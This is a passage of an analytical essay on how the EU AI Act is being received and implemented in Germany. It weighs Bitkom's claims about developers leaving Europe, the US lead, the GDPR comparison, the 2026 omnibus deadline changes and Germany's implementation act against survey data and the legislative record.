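A total also doesn't show which uses grew. If the Act deters companies from using AI, the effect should appear first in sensitive fields such as recruitment, where a company may decide that the paperwork isn't worth it. A rise in marketing texts and customer chatbots is little evidence either way.

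### Developers, experts and the American lead

Bitkom's company surveys can hardly test the prediction that developers will leave. In 2025 only 1 percent of the firms surveyed, about six of 604, expected the Act to affect them as providers. The sample also leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and therefore many startups. A proper test would compare how many founders and researchers, and how much investment, moved into and out of Europe before and after the Act.

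There is some indirect evidence against a general retreat. Among AI users, the share that builds AI into its own products or services rose from 12 percent in 2025 to 20 percent in 2026. As a share of all firms, that is

0.12 × 36 ≈ 4 percent in 2025 and 0.20 × 57 ≈ 11 percent in 2026.

Many of these firms probably build on someone else's model, so this doesn't show that Europe is keeping its model developers. According to the industry association eco, German companies mostly use AI in existing industrial processes and don't develop basic models.

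Developers also have less reason to move than Berg's warning suggests, because the law covers providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer that moves from Heidelberg to Boston must follow the same rules to keep selling in Germany. It can avoid them only by giving up its European customers, which may be acceptable for a young company that plans to start in the American market anyway. The final text also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which addresses part of Berg's concern that general rules would stifle research.

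Europe's lag behind the United States is easier to show, at least among German business customers. In 2026, 76 percent of the firms that used AI used ChatGPT, 35 percent used Microsoft Copilot and 28 percent used Google's Gemini. All three shares had risen since 2025. Only 6 percent used AI functions from the German company SAP, and no firm in the survey reported using models from Mistral, the leading European developer.

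Few AI users had Chinese products either, with only 2 percent using DeepSeek and 1 percent Alibaba's Qwen. But this reflects German customers' preferences more than the quality of Chinese technology, since 54 percent of firms had ruled out Chinese providers the year before.

The American lead predates the Act. In May 2023, while the Act was still a draft, Berg used ChatGPT as his example in speaking of the enormous potential of generative AI. In March 2024, five months before the Act entered into force, Wintergerst wanted to create the conditions for German companies to compete on equal terms with the "strong international players", which implies that they couldn't yet. By summer 2025, 70 percent of German firms with generative AI were using ChatGPT, while Mistral and Aleph Alpha were each used by less than half a percent. Bitkom did most of the interviews for that survey before 2 August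 2025, when the Act's duties for new general-purpose models began.

The timing doesn't completely rule out the Act as a cause, because a pending law can deter investors long before it applies. But the same duties apply to OpenAI, Google and Mistral when they sell in the EU, so the duties can explain the gap only if they burden smaller European developers more. That is plausible for fixed costs such as legal advice, but less plausible for the strictest duties, which apply only to the most powerful models.

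Wintergerst's own explanation in 2025 was mostly commercial. Although 93 percent of firms would prefer AI from Germany, he said German providers would succeed only if their products were as powerful as foreign ones and competitively priced. That takes computing power, electricity, skilled people and capital. Bitkom writes that Germany has too little computing infrastructure and too few skilled people to compete in the long run. Only one of its ten recommendations for making the country an "AI hotspot" is directly about regulation, while most of the others concern money, computing power, skills, data and research. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce and industry, also cites high electricity costs and slow permits for expanding the networks.

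Companies have similar priorities. When asked what the federal government should do for AI in Germany, 51 percent of companies wanted support for German providers, 46 percent wanted a reform of the AI Act, and 34 percent wanted investment in computing infrastructure. Europe's fragmented market is another handicap, but the Act may help with that, since one EU law is easier to follow than 27 national ones. Wintergerst himself warned in March 2024 against a patchwork of national rules.

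The size of Europe's lag also depends on what one compares. "AI is not just about who builds the best language model", Wintergerst said in early 2026, in aidaq.berlin's *Digitalisation of the Economy*. He sees an opening for European providers in smaller, specialised systems. On 30 November 2026, Bitkom (2026) welcomed a draft EU strategy for combining AI with Europe's industrial strengths. If Europe's best chance is in industry, the Act's rules on high-risk AI in regulated products matter most for its competitiveness. Those rules don't apply yet, so their effect on European manufacturers is still unknown.

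## The claim that everything depends on implementation

According to Bitkom, Rohleder ended his criticism of the trilogue deal in December 2023 by asking for "unbureaucratic and well-structured" implementation and quick legal certainty for companies. Wintergerst made implementation his main theme in 2024. The text was almost final by then, so he addressed the German government, the Commission and the future supervisory authorities, who would apply it.

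### Wintergerst's statements of 2024

By 30 January 2024 the German government had settled its position and was likely to approve the Act. Wintergerst said in Bitkom (2024) that this could improve the legal certainty that companies urgently needed. But he said the way the EU and Germany interpreted and applied the rules mattered most, and that they should always weigh the opportunities of AI against the risks. He didn't mention the tiers for general-purpose models, which he had attacked about ten weeks earlier.

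Three days later, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's management was less hopeful, saying the Act in its current form would "hardly" bring more legal certainty, according to Bitkom. Like Wintergerst, she thought the result depended on how member states applied the law, so the two differed mainly in tone.

On 13 March, when the Parliament voted, Wintergerst said the Act left many decisive questions open. On 21 May, in Bitkom's *AI Act nimmt letzte Hürde* (2024), he said its implementation would decide whether AI in Europe got a boost or mainly faced new obstacles. On 31 July, the day before the Act entered into force, he said in Bitkom (2024) that whether Germany and Europe became "places of innovation" for AI or "latecomers" depended decisively on how the Act was fleshed out and implemented. In January he had expected the "Hängepartie" (a long state of limbo) over the law to end, but he now warned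 that implementation must not become another one.

Across the statements from March to July, he asked for:

- a German implementation act soon, so that companies would know what to expect
- a central national authority, clear responsibilities for the other authorities, and enough staff and money for all of them
- regulatory sandboxes (test environments supervised by an authority) that suit small firms and startups
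- Commission guidelines to prevent double regulation, where the AI Act and an older law regulate the same thing
- practical rules for general-purpose models with little bureaucracy, which the AI Office should discuss with industry

These demands are specific enough to check. The general claim is much harder to test, because people can credit good implementation if AI does well in Germany and blame bad implementation if it does badly.

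Germany also had less left to decide than the claim implies. As Wintergerst himself pointed out in May, the Act is directly applicable law. The German parliament could name authorities, set rules on fines and help companies, but it could not take a use off the high-risk list or release a model provider from a duty. Questions such as what level of accuracy is "appropriate" were mainly up to the Commission and the standards bodies. Rohleder's complaint about rigid rules for models is also at odds with the claim, since a rigid law leaves less to implementation.

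### The comparison with the GDPR

Wintergerst and Rohleder both used the GDPR as a warning. According to Bitkom, Wintergerst said in November 2023 that the GDPR still caused legal uncertainty after five years, which showed that regulation must be well made and not just well meant. Rohleder argued in December that experience with the GDPR showed that putting the right aims on paper was not enough. In March 2024 Wintergerst said in a Bitkom release that the German government must not repeat the mistakes of the GDPR by lacing the national "regulatory corset" so tightly that companies had no room to innovate.

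In November Wintergerst criticised how the EU writes laws, and in March he criticised how Germany applies them. Solving one problem wouldn't solve the other, because German authorities can't clarify an unclear EU text by being lenient, and a strict authority can still read a clear text narrowly.

Both laws apply directly in every member state and bind foreign companies that serve the European market. They use broad terms such as "appropriate" measures and leave much of the enforcement to national authorities. In Germany, state and federal authorities share responsibility for supervising data protection, so companies already know the problem of several authorities interpreting the same law.

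But the GDPR affects almost every company, because nearly all of them store data about customers or employees, while the AI Act places few or no duties on most uses of AI. The AI Act also relies on technical standards to spell out its requirements. The GDPR has no comparable system, so companies have had to wait for authorities and courts to clarify its terms. For general-purpose models, the AI Office supervises providers throughout the EU, which leaves little room for 27 different national interpretations. The GDPR's history is therefore a better guide to the AI Act's first years, while standards are missing, than to later years.

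Neither man gave figures for what the GDPR had cost companies. Bitkom's surveys show how widely companies complain about data protection, but not how much they would have invested under a different law. The claim that Germany was too strict needs a comparison with companies in other member states, where the same regulation applies. Pawelczyk (2026) repeated that claim to the Bundestag on Bitkom's behalf in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, also without such a comparison.

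Bitkom had more concrete evidence of problems where the AI Act and the GDPR overlap. According to its June 2025 paper, *AI Act Simplification*, the AI Act allowed organisations to use sensitive data to counter bias only where "strictly necessary", whereas the GDPR's test is "necessary". Bitkom also objected that some organisations would have to assess the effects of the same system twice, once for data protection and once for fundamental rights.

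### Whether a flawed law was better than none

The KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, was more worried about having no law at all. On 26 January 2024, when Germany's approval still seemed uncertain, KI Bundesverband (2024) asked whether the Act's failure might do greater collateral damage. It argued that the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could delay a replacement and leave conventional industry unsure for months about using AI products. It called rejection risky, but also criticised the Act's definition of AI and wanted quick corrections if the Act passed.

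The KI Bundesverband had already welcomed the trilogue deal in *EU AI Act* (2023), one day after Rohleder condemned it. Yet it shared some of Bitkom's objections. It doubted that computing power was a good measure of a model's risk, for example, because developers were moving towards smaller models. It also wanted a fair division of duties between model developers and the companies that build on their models.

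Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband disagreed less about the law's faults than about how much harm a delay would do. In November 2023 Wintergerst was willing to accept a delay to get a better text. The KI Bundesverband may have been concerned about delay because its members sell AI to other companies, and customers who don't know the rules may put off buying.

Rights groups thought the deal gave companies too much freedom. They objected that developers could opt out of having their systems classified as high-risk, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "huge flaws" would remain in the final text. These comments, from December 2023, were not a reply to Wintergerst, but they are relevant to his demand for light implementation. If authorities rarely check the exemptions providers claim, companies with an interest in the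 outcome will in effect decide whether their own systems are high-risk. The well-staffed authorities Wintergerst demanded would reduce that danger if they used the staff for inspections as well as advice.

### From applying the law to changing it

In 2025 Bitkom began asking for changes to the Act itself. It declared its work on the implementation act in the German lobbying register on 21 June 2024 (*Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act*, 2024), and declared its work on changing the AI Act in a separate entry on 18 July 2025.

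It cited the lack of technical standards as the reason. In May 2025, Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* asked the Commission to extend the deadlines for high-risk systems by at least 24 months. According to the June paper, the high-risk rules were to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies might not have all the standards ready before December 2026. Companies often need more than 12 months to adopt a single standard, and Bitkom expected about 35 to be relevant.

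Bitkom wrote both papers, and they list only staff as contacts. Wintergerst made the same argument in 2025 when he warned about high-risk AI. Rohleder is not known to have commented on the delay.

Bitkom's call for legal certainty is in tension with its request that lawmakers reopen a law that is less than a year old. Bitkom argues that a fixed date is of little use to a company that can't find out what it has to do by then. This is convincing for the high-risk rules, because a manufacturer that develops its own method of complying risks having an authority reject it.

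The argument is weaker for the paper's other proposals. Bitkom also wanted to delete the EU database of high-risk systems and the authorities' right to see source code, and neither has much to do with missing standards. It even wanted to delete the law's remedy for late standards, which allows the Commission to issue "common specifications" in their place. Bitkom argued that this option discourages companies from working on standards. But it conceded in a footnote that complying without standards or common specifications can be more burdensome than complying with common specifications, which also carry a presumption of conformity.

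According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of at most 16 months. The proposal was part of a "digital omnibus" that also covered data protection and cybersecurity.

In Bitkom (2025), Wintergerst said the package was "not sufficient" to clear Europe's regulatory jungle and called many of its changes cosmetic. He said it went in the right direction but stopped after a short distance. He also complained that it was still unresolved how the AI Act's rules could be adapted to individual sectors such as industry, health care and finance. He said nothing about the delay, although Bitkom had been asking for one since May. The same day, the KI Bundesverband welcomed the delay in *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025) and said it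 met one of the association's long-standing demands.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The EU institutions separated the AI changes from the rest of the package so that the new deadlines could take effect before the old ones, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The text entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

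| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for national regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

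The high-risk rules start 16 months late for listed uses and 12 months late for products, while Bitkom wanted a delay of at least 24 months. By Bitkom's reasoning, the date for listed uses is nearly late enough, because companies would have a year to adopt the standards if these were complete in December 2026. But lawmakers replaced the proposed link to standards with fixed dates. Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are late again, companies will face the same shortage of time in 2027.

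The reopening also forced companies to choose, for eight months, between preparing for August 2026 and betting on a delay. The Spanish law firm Garrigues said the publication on 24 July came "at the very last minute". BVDW, another German association, which represents the digital business sector, had supported the delay but would have preferred a separate procedure for it because it feared the old deadlines would pass during the talks. Companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to and may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

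The final text went further than the Commission's proposal in reducing double regulation. The Parliament and the Council also amended the EU's machinery regulation, so the AI Act no longer applies directly to the products that regulation covers. The Commission can instead add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. For medical devices, toys, lifts and some other products, the Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where sector law has similar requirements, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council press release. It must also publish guidance on how companies in regulated sectors can comply with as little burden as possible. These changes address much of what Wintergerst had asked for in 2024 and part of his November 2025 complaint about individual sectors.

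Dehmel, not Wintergerst or Rohleder, gave Bitkom's reaction to the political agreement of 7 May. In Bitkom (2026), she welcomed the delay and the solution for machinery, but wanted the same solution for medical devices and radio equipment, and more time for the transparency duties.

Wintergerst had called for regulatory sandboxes to help small firms and startups with the Act, but the omnibus gave member states another year to set them up. The sandboxes should still open before the high-risk rules apply, though only four months before the rules for listed uses.

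Lawmakers granted much of what Bitkom wanted, but this doesn't show that Bitkom persuaded them. The electrical industry association ZVEI (2025) also asked in June 2025 for deadlines tied to the standards. Bavaria's digital minister says he was the first in Germany to call publicly for a delay, in May 2025 (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026). The Council traces the simplification programme to a request by EU leaders in October 2024 and to two reports on Europe's economy by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The standards were also late, which gave the Commission a reason to act regardless of what the associations wanted.

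### The German implementation act

In May 2024, Wintergerst asked for a German bill "promptly". The cabinet adopted one on 11 February 2026, six months after the EU's deadline for naming the authorities. Wintergerst said that day that the German law would decide whether the AI Act became an "innovation project or a bureaucracy project" in Germany (Bitkom, *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland*, 2026). Bitkom's English version, *AI Act comes to Germany*, reads "a driver of innovation or a bureaucracy project". The digital minister, Wildberger, used a similar contrast in March, when he told the Bundestag that Germany and Europe would either set the pace in AI or be driven by others (*Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

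Wintergerst called the choice of the Federal Network Agency as the central body "a pragmatic approach". He doubted whether just over 60 additional staff could do the work unless the authorities used AI extensively themselves. He also wanted companies applying to a sandbox to get a reliable answer within 30 days. The cabinet's draft had a similar rule for real-world tests of AI, which counted as approved if the authority didn't reply within 30 days, according to KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026).

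He warned mainly about the independent bodies that test high-risk systems. He said companies needed their approval "in many cases", and that long waits would slow innovation as they had under the EU's medical devices regulation. This is a serious risk for medical devices and other products that already need outside testing. It hardly affects systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Providers of most of these systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, can carry out the assessment themselves. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition.

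The Bundestag passed Germany's implementing act in June 2026, and the government published it on 28 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency responsible unless it names another authority, which it often does. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, and the existing product safety authorities supervise AI in the products they already oversee. State authorities are responsible when public bodies of the 16 federal states use AI, and when media companies use it for journalism or advertising. A centre at the Federal Network Agency coordinates all these authorities and advises them on difficult cases.

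Germany therefore has a central contact point but not a single authority. This is close to Wintergerst's request in July 2024 for a central authority and clear responsibilities for the others. Coordination is the weak point because the contact point cannot give the other authorities instructions, as the internet industry association eco (2026) complained. Dehmel warned on the day of the vote that Germany could end up with "16 different interpretations" instead of one (Bitkom 2026). Her example was AI in state public bodies, so a company that sells hiring software only to private employers faces little risk of this, while one that sells software to schools in several states may have to deal with several authorities.

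Judged by the main lesson that Wintergerst drew from the GDPR, the text of the act is encouraging for companies. eco welcomed it as a one-to-one implementation of the EU's requirements, without extra German duties. German authorities could still read those requirements more strictly than other authorities do, but for high-risk systems this can't start to become clear before December 2027. A Bundestag committee added a clause requiring the government to review the new structure of authorities within 18 months. That period ends in early 2028, when the high-risk rules for listed uses will have applied for only about two months.
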